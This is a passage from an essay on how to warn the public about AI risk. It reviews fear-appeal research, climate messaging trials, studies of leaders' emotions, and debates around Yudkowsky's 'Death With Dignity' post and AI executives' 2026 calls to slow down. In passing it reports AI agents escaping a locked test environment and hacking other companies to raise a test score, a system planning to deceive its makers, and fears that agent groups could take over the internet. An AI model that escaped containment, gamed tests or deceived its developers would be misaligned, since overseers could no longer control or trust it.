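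The newer meta-analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín covers 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and leaves out attitudes. It overlaps heavily with the 2015 one, and the overall effect was similar, at 0.31. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the remedy works, and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made no measurable difference.

They also examined 19 comparisons from experiments in which everyone received a frightening message but only some also received encouraging information about efficacy. The information had an effect of 0.79, more than twice the overall effect of fear. This fits the critics' view that efficacy matters more, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable. In some of these experiments, the other group read that the remedy was difficult or ineffective, which would widen the gap between the groups.

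Researchers still disagree about how much fear contributes, but they agree that a frightening message should include a remedy and a reason to think it works.

### From vaccines to AI laws

The finding about one-time acts probably applies to AI, since phoning a representative once demands less than changing a habit. The finding about levels of fear probably applies too, so a speaker who has said that AI could kill everyone is unlikely to gain much by describing how people would die.

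The null result for self-efficacy is less likely to apply to AI risk. Most people already know they can get vaccinated, so reassuring them that they can tells them little, but many people, like the Minnesota truck driver, don't believe they can influence AI. They also need to believe in a joint effort, and the health experiments seldom involved explaining one.

The size of the effect may not be the same for AI either. For environmental or social topics, the closest to AI, Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06. At that size, a person from the frightened group would score higher than someone from the other group about 52% of the time. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for similar topics, with wide uncertainty, but they counted attitudes as well as intentions and behaviour. Each figure comes from 13 or fewer comparisons.

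Warnings about extinction emphasise how severe the danger is but can leave listeners unsure whether it will affect them. In the 2015 meta-analysis, messages had a clear effect on behaviour when they stressed the listener's own risk as well as severity, but not when they stressed severity alone. A speaker should therefore say when the danger might arrive and whom it would affect, as far as the evidence allows.

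Giving worried people a small personal task, such as using chatbots less, is meant to make them feel less helpless, but it may leave them thinking they have done their part when the danger is no smaller. It may also fail to change what they do. Climate campaigners have used calculators that tell people their own carbon footprint, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which compared many strategies in one experiment, found that this feedback did not change behaviour.

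### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison than tetanus, because no one can stop it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" account of the effects of climate change. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

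Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could then have real trees planted by completing pages of a tedious task. Each page had 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight.

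The gloomy message increased willingness to share the most, by 12.1% compared with the control group, including among people who doubted climate change. But it also reduced tree planting, and it reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was very low to moderate. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3%, and writing a letter to a future adult raised policy support the most, by 2.6%.

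Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the gloom may have made planting a few trees seem futile, which is what Witte's model would predict. Another possible reason is that the messages that reduced planting took the longest, leaving participants tired and less patient with the task. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, but five other messages now appeared to increase planting.

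A more hopeful message described problems people had solved together, such as damage to the ozone layer. It raised support for climate policy among people with moderate to high belief in climate change, and raised belief even among sceptics. Like the other ten, it did not increase tree planting.

The loss of policy support is a particular concern for AI. Participants' average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100, so most were well above the range where gloom backfired. Far fewer people think AI is likely to cause human extinction. If the same pattern holds for AI, a gloomy message could get many shares while putting off undecided people whose support a law needs. This is a guess from climate change to AI, and guesses about these effects are unreliable. Academics whom the researchers asked to predict the results among Americans could not forecast the effects on tree planting.

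### Fear and hope about AI

An Oxford master's experiment from before 2025 tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI itself. Johanna, who posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles said that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

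| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three, with the highest average after the hopeful article |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | Highest after the fearful article |
| Intention to read more or start a conversation | Slightly higher after the fearful and hopeful articles |

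The fearful article raised the share of people who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. It also cut the share who called the risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's level. But readers found the article less credible, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk.

People who felt more fear supported regulation more, so the hopeful article's result on regulation doesn't mean that feeling hopeful makes people want rules. Johanna attributes the article's success partly to its credibility and partly to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. The article may therefore have helped by raising response efficacy.

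People who felt more hopeful tended to support a pause less. This is reasonable, because someone who has just read that efforts to reduce the risk are going well has less reason to want development stopped. A speaker who wants a pause should therefore explain why a pause would work and avoid general reassurance about progress in AI safety.

These results are only a first indication. Each tone was tested with one article, so any difference in their effects could come from an example or the wording instead of the emotion. Johanna also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, had trouble choosing the statistical analysis, and asks readers to interpret the results with caution. The experiment did not record whether people did what they said they would do.

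The study was also too small to rank the articles by their effect on views about regulation, where the differences weren't statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, which is nearly as large as the average effect of fear appeals. The hopeful article may have been better than the fearful one, equally good or slightly worse.

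Later AI experiments only partly test these findings. Hoes and Gilardi's results with extinction headlines fit the finding on perceived risk, but neither they nor Battiston and colleagues compared a frightening message about extinction with one that also offered a remedy.

### Do people shut out thoughts of extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues use *terror management theory* to support their claim that people avoid thinking about death. According to this theory, people who are reminded of their own death first push the thought away, then protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and their view of the world. They expect most people to notice a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it, and suggest that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with such messages.

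Research on fear appeals gives this claim little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues collected 248 samples, 89 of which involved messages that used the word "death". Their analysis did not support the predictions that mentioning death would work better after a delay or that its effect would depend on how the recommended act related to people's self-esteem.

Mentioning death may weaken a message at first. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16 when researchers measured the outcome on the same day, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. They treat these effects as equal because the 95% intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. The gap of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.08, so it would pass the usual significance test if it were the only comparison. Messages that mentioned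 death still had a positive effect on the same day, and the effect was 0.35 when researchers waited more than two weeks.

A project called Many Labs 4 also cast doubt on the theory. Researchers at many laboratories repeated a classic experiment on *mortality salience*, the effect of reminding people that they will die, and failed to reproduce the original result. The experiment concerned how people defend their view of the world, so the failure doesn't show that people are comfortable thinking about death. But it does make the theory a weak basis for predicting how they will react to a warning about AI.

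Trippenbach and colleagues also give two counterexamples, both involving death. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with drawing public attention to the issue, and they describe intense public interest in the suicide of a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. They attribute the film's success to many viewers' memories of bombed cities in the Second World War. If they are right, the worst danger from AI is hard to communicate because it is unfamiliar, not because it involves death.

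Some people surely avoid the subject because it frightens them. But many Americans tell pollsters that they worry about human survival, so they have evidently taken in the idea. If they do nothing about it, that may be because they think extinction is unlikely, have more urgent problems or see nothing useful to do.

### One message in two versions

A campaigner who wants a law requiring independent safety tests sends the message below to American voters. This version uses only fear.

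| Sentence | What it should do |
|---|---|
| "In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked other companies to get a better score on a test." | Make the danger believable by starting with something that happened |
| "Some researchers fear that people could permanently lose control of more powerful systems, and that this could kill everyone." | Show how severe the danger is |
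| "That would include you and your family." | Make clear that the listener is at risk |
| "Companies are racing to build these systems, and nobody has stopped them." | Create urgency, though listeners may conclude that nobody can stop them |

The version with a remedy keeps the first three sentences and replaces the last one with these.

| Sentence | What it should do |
|---|---|
| "Researchers disagree about how likely this is." | Make the message more credible and accurate, perhaps at the cost of some alarm |
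| "A law requiring independent tests before release would give outsiders a chance to catch dangerous behaviour early." | Explain why the remedy could work, which has the best support in the fear-appeal research |
| "Tests won't catch everything." | Keep the promise honest |
| "Countries have acted together before, when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer." | Show that joint action can succeed |
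| "Please phone your representative this week and ask for this law." | Give the listener a single, definite act |

Admitting that tests have limits should do little harm. Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals were not significantly less effective when they cast doubt on the remedy, although only 17 comparisons included such doubts. The second version leaves out how many Americans already support safety standards because, in the climate experiment, telling people how many others were concerned had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing.

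The fear-only version will probably raise more concern, and perhaps be shared more. The version with a remedy should win more support for the law and more phone calls, but nobody has tested these two messages. A campaigner who tests them should include a third group that reads only the sentences about the law and the phone call. If that group makes as many calls as the group that reads the full version, the frightening sentences aren't increasing calls.

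## How groups respond to a leader's emotion and force

Whether a speaker looks furious, calm, ashamed or defeated can affect how listeners respond to the same warning. This matters most when a group looks to the speaker for direction, because members may adopt the speaker's mood as well as their view of the danger.

In his theory of *emotions as social information*, the psychologist Gerben van Kleef describes two ways a leader's emotion affects followers. Followers may catch the feeling, which psychologists call *emotional contagion*. A cheerful leader puts them in a better mood, and they like the leader more for it. They may also treat the emotion as evidence of how the work is going, and infer that it is probably going badly if the leader is angry or well if the leader is happy.

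These effects can oppose each other. People who catch a manager's anger may cooperate less, but they may also try harder if they conclude from it that their work isn't good enough. *Searing sentiment or cold calculation?* (Van Kleef, Homan and colleagues, 2009) reviews earlier research that fits both predictions. In one experiment, teams put in more effort when their leader was in a bad mood and coordinated better when their leader was in a good mood.

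### The same words, angry or cheerful

Van Kleef and colleagues predicted that the more effective emotion for a leader to show would depend on followers' *epistemic motivation*, their wish to understand a situation thoroughly. They expected followers with high epistemic motivation to think about what the leader's anger means, and those with less to go mostly by how it makes them feel.

In one experiment, 140 students at a Dutch university worked in 35 teams of four. Each team played a military simulation in which members controlled different vehicles and had to cooperate to disable intruders without hitting friendly forces. After a practice round, each team watched a recording of an actor posing as their leader, who listed things to improve, such as working fast and communicating efficiently. He gave every team the same feedback, but for 18 teams he frowned, clenched his fists and said he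 was really angry, and for the other 17 he smiled and said he was really happy.

Averaged over all the teams, the leader's emotion made almost no difference to the score. But teams high in epistemic motivation did better after anger, and teams low in it did better after cheerfulness. The published coefficient implies that teams one standard deviation above the average in epistemic motivation scored about 7,700 points higher after anger than after cheerfulness, while teams one standard deviation below scored about 8,800 points lower. Both differences are large relative to the average score of 23,134.

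Questionnaire answers fit the theory. Teams high in epistemic motivation scored better when members thought the leader had been dissatisfied with them. The other teams scored better when members liked the leader and he had made them feel good.

With only 35 teams, though, both main differences barely reached statistical significance. No team had a calm leader, so it is unclear whether anger spurred on the thoughtful teams or cheerfulness made them complacent. Members also filled in the questionnaire after the game, when they had some idea of how well they had played.

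Van Kleef found a similar split by personality in a later experiment, reported in *On Angry Leaders and Agreeable Followers*. Teams of less agreeable people performed better with an angry leader, and teams of more agreeable people with a happy one. Agreeable people with an angry leader felt the most overworked. A manager who knows four people well might be able to use this, but a speaker addressing thousands will have both kinds of people in the audience.

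### Where force starts to hurt

According to one theory of anger at work, people can show too little anger as well as too much. If they hide it, nobody learns that there is a problem, but if they express it too strongly, others focus on them instead of the problem. In *Leadership in the Locker Room*, Staw, DeCelles and de Goey (2019) looked for this pattern in basketball coaches.

In 1996 the researchers recruited 23 high school and college teams near Berkeley, California, and had an assistant on each team tape the coach's half-time talks, 304 in all. Raters scored each talk from 1 to 5 for unpleasant emotion, which included disappointment and unhappiness as well as anger. The researchers then looked at how many more points the team scored than its opponents in the second half, allowing for the half-time score and both teams' records.

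Teams tended to do better after harsher talks, up to a harshness rating of 4.11, above which the fitted curve turned downwards. But the average rating was 1.88, with a standard deviation of 0.58, which puts the turning point nearly four standard deviations above average. At most about 19 of the 304 talks could have been that harsh, whatever the distribution of ratings, and the real number is probably much smaller. Staw and colleagues caution that the pattern may hold only at the extremes.

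Coaches also chose how harsh to be. A coach may shout at a team that is playing below its ability and would have recovered anyway. Adjusting for the half-time score only partly corrects for this.

To test cause and effect, the researchers played 75-second clips to 283 people who had played school or college sport. The clips came from three talks by one coach, which raters had judged mild, average and harsh. Participants imagined being on the team and rated how hard the team would try in the second half. They expected less effort after the harsh clip than after the average one, but their ratings for the mild and average clips did not clearly differ.

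The harsh clip was only about one standard deviation above average, or roughly 2.5 on the scale, far below the 4.11 at which the curve turned down in real games. Both studies suggest that a leader can be too forceful, but the limits they suggest differ widely, so a speaker can't use them to work out how much anger is safe.

In *How negativity motivates players*, an interview with the German broadcaster DW, de Goey said managers could sometimes let their frustration out but warned them not to do it every time. The research did not test how often a leader can do this. One reason for the advice, according to Van Kleef's theory, is that followers can't learn how the work is going from the anger of a leader who is always angry.

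### What a charismatic style adds

A speaker can also be forceful without being unpleasant. *Just Words?* (Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, 2021) defines charisma as the ability to convey information in a symbolic, value-based and emotional way, and breaks it into techniques that people can learn. The verbal ones include metaphors, stories, rhetorical questions, contrasts, ambitious goals and confidence that the group can reach them. The nonverbal ones are gestures, facial expressions and a lively voice.

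They tested these techniques on temporary workers an agency had hired to stuff envelopes for a children's hospital appeal in Birmingham, England. Groups of workers heard an actor give a five-minute speech about why the job mattered, then took the materials home. Some heard a decent standard speech, which used the verbal techniques 16 times in 41 sentences. Others heard a charismatic version with the same number of words and very similar content, which used them 44 times in 48 sentences. The rest heard the standard speech and could also earn 12 pence for every envelope beyond 220.

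Workers who heard a charismatic speech completed about 17% more envelopes than those who heard a standard one, with no loss of quality. A bonus raised output by about 20%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of the speech. This is unusually good evidence that style matters, because the workers did a real job and did not know they were in an experiment. But only 106 people took part, and the experiment used just one speech of each kind, so a single well-chosen story could account for much of the difference.

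It is also unclear why the speech worked. When the researchers showed both versions to about 300 people online, those who saw the charismatic one did not find the work more meaningful or report different emotions. Simple contagion therefore seems an unlikely explanation, unless it requires people to be physically together.

Later laboratory experiments suggest that a charismatic speech has more effect when people watch it together. Groups of four played a game in which each person could keep money or pay it into a common pot that benefited everyone. The group did best if everyone paid in, but each person earned more by holding back. A charismatic speech raised contributions by about 19% when the group watched it together. When people watched it alone, the effect was smaller and less certain.

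The contributions of people who watched together held up better over the ten rounds than those of people who watched alone. The researchers asked participants what they expected from one another and could rule out higher expectations as the main explanation. Group and solo viewing took place in separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. Still, a speech at a meeting may have more effect than the same speech sent to each member as a video.

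### From teams to a movement

The people in these studies had a set task, knew what counted as success, and worked for minutes or hours under someone who could tell them what to improve. A movement to prevent an AI catastrophe differs in most of these respects. Its members disagree about whether to do technical research, lobby or protest. They can leave whenever they like, and outsiders can read what the leaders tell them.

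A basketball player can look at the scoreboard, but someone who wonders whether AI safety research is succeeding has little to go on besides the opinions of a few experienced people, and may read a great deal into their moods. What followers infer from a leader's mood about how things stand could therefore matter more in a movement than in a laboratory, and these inferences are harder to check.

A leader's anger may also be less useful when nobody knows which work would reduce the danger. Players can infer from a coach's anger that they would do better if they tried harder, which helps if lack of effort is the problem, but otherwise more effort may go into the wrong work. Followers of a leader who seems defeated may infer that effort makes no difference, but none of these experiments included a defeated leader.

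The teams that did well under an angry leader were more thoughtful only in comparison with other Dutch students, and the leader was angry about a task they had just practised and were about to repeat. These results are therefore weak evidence that AI researchers would respond well to anger, even if they like to think things through.

### "Death With Dignity"

The best-known example of a leader's gloom in AI safety is a post from 1 April 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced a new "Death With Dignity" strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety non-profit he co-founded.

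Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or even try very hard. At best, somebody at an AI company might notice signs that a system was planning to deceive its makers, but management would carry on anyway because the signs would be uncertain and rivals would be close behind. Since he thought survival was out of reach, he suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

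He defined dignity technically as an increase in the logarithm of the odds of survival. If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds counts as one unit of dignity. One unit raises a 50% chance to 67%, but raises a 0.001% chance to only 0.002%. The first improvement adds almost 17,000 times as much to the chance of survival, yet both count as the same amount of dignity. The scale gives people who think the odds are terrible a goal they can reach, but it would mislead anyone who used it to compare work in a hopeless situation with work in a promising one.

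Yudkowsky spends much of the post explaining what dignity rules out. He says readers shouldn't stop trying, because that would lower the odds, and shouldn't persuade themselves that a clever scheme will work just because the alternative is too painful. They shouldn't go through the streets wailing, because onlookers would then associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions. They also shouldn't lie to keep up other people's spirits. Yudkowsky added that he had burned himself out to some degree when the odds seemed closer to 50%, and was now trying a little less hard. At the end, an imagined reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky gives an answer that can be taken either way.

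The post's instructions were to keep working, but its title suggested preparing to die. Readers' reactions depended on which of the two they focused on. One wrote that the post had made them cry. Another wrote that it had finally convinced them to work on alignment, because the experts evidently had no idea what to do. An early and popular reply rejected aiming for a dignified death, whatever the odds, because it felt like giving up.

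Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, made the most careful version of this complaint. He found the strategy's name demotivating, though he did not dispute the strategy itself. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill people ending their lives. He proposed "playing to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly does this by working out which unlikely cards would still win the game and preparing for them. Such a player knows the odds are poor but stays alert until the game is over.

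Ladish also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. He said he was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was.

Other readers criticized his slogan. A card player knows every card in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways an AI catastrophe could be avoided. Someone who believes they have found the only way out may take reckless risks for it and ruin a better one they hadn't noticed. Another reader worried that a hundred people, each playing to their own outs, could get in one another's way. Ladish thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to make plans at all. He was confident that the new phrase helped him but much less confident that it would help others.

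Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained the post in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares approved. He wrote that only the title and the last answer were jokes, and that the rest honestly described what Yudkowsky believed and an attitude that kept him going. MIRI had not given up and did not require its staff to share the view. Bensinger had surveyed MIRI's researchers a year earlier, and the five who replied put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five were far more hopeful than an outsider would have guessed from the post.

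Bensinger also objected to holding gloomy estimates to a higher standard than cheerful ones, since both are claims about the world. When another reader complained that people had been left with no idea what to do, he listed some options, including new approaches to alignment and building skilled teams that could exploit a breakthrough. The list was useful, but most readers of the post probably never saw it because it was deep in a discussion with more than 500 comments.

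A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, tcelferact, later asked for such lists to come first. Posts with titles like "We're All Gonna Die" were so hard to read that tcelferact was using the forum less. The user suggested that writers ask themselves what they wanted readers to do as a result. Yudkowsky's harrowing article in Time magazine passed this test because he asked readers to support particular policies. Some replied that truth should take priority over mood. The request is compatible with that, since tcelferact opposed self-censorship and rejected a proposal to let users filter out the pessimistic posts, because they would then miss only the bad news.

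MIRI itself changed its strategy rather than giving up. In its first newsletter after a long break, MIRI (2024) reported that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt the most advanced AI development. It had made public communication and policy its top priority. Despair about one remedy can evidently lead people to look for another, at least in an organisation whose leaders are used to working with a low chance of success.

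### Borrowed judgement

*Deference* means adopting a belief because a trusted person holds it, without judging the argument. The statistician Haggstrom (2024) worried about Yudkowsky's gloom because of deference. Many alignment researchers admire Yudkowsky as a pioneer, so they are the people his pessimism is most likely to dishearten.

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel thought deference to Yudkowsky explained the impact of "Death With Dignity", since the post contained no substantial new arguments and he could not imagine a similar one by anybody else having nearly as large an effect. He believed its conclusion was wrong and, if widely accepted, would distort decisions about careers and funding and harm people's mental health. He responded with a list of Yudkowsky's past predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident, including early ones about nanotechnology.

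Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the list and should have explained how he made it. One critic replied that anyone who breaks new ground will get things wrong, and that Yudkowsky had earned deference about which ideas to take seriously, if not about exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that the people concerned already took the risk seriously and now needed to know whether its probability was nearer 5% or 99%. He added that having an idea first does not make someone a reliable judge of how likely it is.

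His evidence for deference has a gap, though. One of Yudkowsky's defenders noted that Yudkowsky had said more or less the same thing, in the same words, in a widely read discussion the previous November. That discussion apparently caused much less of a stir. Yudkowsky's authority was behind both, so authority alone can't explain the difference. Presenting the view as an official announcement with "death" in the title probably contributed a lot.

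Deference also makes a group look more certain than it is. Suppose a listener starts out thinking a danger has a 1% chance of being real, and should double the odds each time an independent expert confirms it. After ten independent confirmations, the chance is about 91%. If nine of the ten experts copied the tenth, the chance should be only about 2%. A listener who can't tell which experts copied may end up at 91% because of one person's opinion.

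Tsvi (2025), who worked on AI risk for years, describes his own deference to Yudkowsky in *The problem of graceful deference*. When people asked him in 2016 why he studied decision theory, he gave a long technical justification. He now wishes he had begun by saying that he did it mainly because Yudkowsky did. He thinks many people deferred in the same way, and that as a result the field put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI.

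Tsvi asks people to say when they are deferring, not to stop, since nobody can be an expert on everything. A critic can then examine Yudkowsky's reasons instead of arguing with what seems to be everyone's opinion. In reply, the researcher Wei Dai partly blamed Yudkowsky for writing in a highly confident style and not pushing back when others deferred to him. Dai added that people who meant to spend their careers on the problem could have judged the big questions for themselves.

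### Soares on courage

Three years after "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky's co-author Soares argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that most people who worry about AI do not sound sure enough. Listeners pick up on a speaker's social cues, he writes. If a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful, but they are more likely to treat it as a serious and sensible concern if the speaker does.

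He uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what one believes, not speaking loudly or arrogantly. His example of someone who lacks it is a person who fears superintelligence but says only that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. A courageous speaker can politely tell a senator what they believe, offer to explain why, and cooperate on other matters if the senator disagrees.

Soares's evidence comes mostly from his own meetings and from early readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

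The book's endorsements surprised him too. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise and one said he had no time. Almost everyone they reached through distant personal connections also responded well, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry.

Soares openly acknowledges who is missing from this list. Few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied. Most AI professionals and elected officials declined to comment, although some officials praised the book privately. He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of whom they had approached, but it became disorganized, so nobody can calculate the overall success rate.

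The evidence also supports his main claim less than it seems to. At the dinner, the official was already worried and said so after the other guests had been timid, so he can't have caught his conviction from them. The story shows that they had misjudged what he thought, which is a different reason to speak plainly. Similarly, people who endorsed the book had its arguments to consider, so their praise is weak evidence about the effect of a confident manner.

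Soares gives an example of how hard such evidence is to interpret. A friend of his had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that Soares says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised making the danger of extinction much more explicit. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have succeeded, while Soares concluded that nobody would believe people who warned of extinction but asked only for annual reports. Soares accepts that the outcome fits both views. The endorsements later moved his friend somewhat towards his view, but the friend pointed out that what worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

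A commenter agreed that speakers should be confident but thought they shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious. The listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are an idiot, or is an ideologue who doesn't realise how many people disagree. Either way, it becomes awkward to say "actually, that's not obvious to me", and the speaker never hears the real objection. The commenter tries to signal which claims are easier to accept, and treats "AI is a huge deal" as much easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take control.

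Soares answered that he did not want anyone to pretend. Part of the disagreement disappears once people separate how confidently they speak from the probability they assign. Another commenter, who did not believe the book's title, suggested that people find the position they can defend without embarrassment and state it plainly. For many, that position will be that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

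Confident speakers can overstate their case. In the same discussion, Soares remarked that hardly anyone who had studied the issue thought the chance of danger was really small. Readers promptly pointed to informed sceptics who put it at about 1%.

### Conviction, anger, urgency and despair

A speaker can have any of these four without the others, and the evidence for each is different, but people often treat them as one thing when they debate how forceful a warning should be.

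The case for showing conviction is good but mostly indirect. Listeners plausibly take embarrassment as a sign of doubt, and the charismatic techniques that raised output include expressing confidence that people can reach a goal. But Antonakis and colleagues deliberately gave both speeches the same degree of moral conviction, so their result doesn't show what conviction adds by itself. The safest way to show conviction is to state a personal judgement without apology, such as "I think this could kill us, and this is why."

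A speaker can also revise a personal judgement more gracefully than a claim they called obvious. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The same article says some of the biggest problems remain unsolved. When a specialist's estimate changes that much, listeners have good reason to distrust anyone who says the matter is beyond dispute.

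Experiments directly support the use of anger, but almost all of them concern leaders who were displeased with their own team. People who warn about AI are more often angry with companies. Their followers may then infer that someone has wronged them, which could unite them without improving their work. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, replying to tcelferact, favoured anger, arguing that it rallies people against a shared threat while despair leaves them passive. He acknowledged that anger also encourages tribalism and can lead to violence, and he offered no evidence about AI in particular.

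The cause of the anger probably matters as well. Wang, Restubog and colleagues (2018) propose in *Does Anger Expression Help or Harm Leader Effectiveness?* that followers respond differently to anger about incompetence than to anger about dishonesty, and that their response also depends on which leader is angry. People might therefore listen more to a campaigner who is angry at a company for breaking a specific promise than to one who is angry at the industry in general. Even then, the company's staff may feel accused and talk about the campaigner's temper instead of the promise.

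None of these studies isolated urgency. Van Kleef's actor told every team to work fast, whether he was angry or cheerful. De Goey's example of justified pressure was a project due at the end of the weekend, which has a fixed date and a known task, while AI risk has neither. Tsvi thinks the widespread assumption that human-level AI is less than a decade away is overconfident, and that it seems more of a consensus than it is because people copy it from one another. If a predicted date passes and nothing happens, the people who announced it will find it harder to get others to listen, as advisers in the investment experiments did after giving bad advice.

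Urgency is also tiring. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can fight at maximum effort all the time. *Consider chilling out in 2028* accepts that the concern about AI is real but describes the desperate tone around it as unhealthy, as if people were transfixed by the horror. A speaker who believes time is short should explain why, give a range of dates, and ask for something people can finish.

No experimental evidence supports expressing despair, and accounts of its effects conflict. One reader of "Death With Dignity" took up alignment research and another wept, while an established researcher lost motivation. People who quietly gave up are unlikely to have commented, so the harm may be larger than the comments suggest. Van Kleef's theory gives some reason to expect harm, because followers can both catch a leader's despair and infer from it that effort is useless.

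A very pessimistic speaker can be honest without displaying despair by stating the probability and then saying what would change it. Less pessimistic speakers can use a better message from *Success without dignity*, which is that things could still go many different ways, and that this is when extra effort is worth the most. Because that is a claim about the odds, only someone who believes it should use it.

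It would be easy to compare Yudkowsky's slogan, "die with dignity", with Ladish's, "play to your outs". Researchers could give several hundred people who are considering work on AI safety the same bleak estimate and list of tasks, with half seeing them under Yudkowsky's slogan and half under Ladish's. A third group would get the same material without a slogan. Counting how many people in each group complete a task within a month would provide better evidence than more comments would.

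## Who should speak, to the public and to specialists

Most listeners can't check a claim about AI for themselves, so they judge the person making it. In September 2026, several AI executives said the technology was advancing too fast. AI executives know more about the most advanced systems than almost anyone, but most Americans distrust them.

### What makes a speaker believable

Listeners have to judge whether a speaker knows the truth and is telling it. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on disputed topics, including whether anyone could yet build a working atomic submarine. Some students thought the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students learned the facts equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, but more of them adopted an article's view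 when they trusted its source. Four weeks later this advantage had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the arguments better than where they had read them. The choice of speaker may therefore matter more for influencing an imminent vote than for changing long-term beliefs.

Speakers seem more honest when they argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, people read the views of a convicted criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts should have. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him. When he argued for stronger ones, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

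Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken explained this in 1978 by distinguishing two suspicions. Listeners may think a speaker has seen only one side of a question (*knowledge bias*) or knows the truth but won't say it (*reporting bias*). In their experiment, a speech against a company that polluted a river was more persuasive when people thought the speaker had a business background or was addressing business supporters.

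An AI executive who warns about AI can overcome the suspicion of reporting bias (not saying what they really think), but only if listeners believe the warning hurts the company. The suspicion of knowledge bias (having a skewed view of the facts) is harder to overcome, since an executive surrounded by worried researchers may have absorbed their worry. A campaigner whose donations depend on alarm faces suspicion too. A university researcher with no money from AI companies or campaign groups is less exposed to both suspicions, but may know little about systems the companies haven't released.

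### The executives' calls to slow down

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of rival companies endorsed a slowdown within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction that evening.

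In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first is that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which had greatly sped up progress since about the summer. The second is that he thought a more capable group of AI agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face hack could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

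He proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so even if its rivals did not. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose to stop training models.

### Sincerity and self-interest

Critics argued that the executives had self-interested reasons for their warnings. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings advertise the product, because investors who pay record sums expect a uniquely powerful technology, and nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. GZERO Media adds in an analysis that a slowdown would suit companies that were struggling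 to finance and build data centres.

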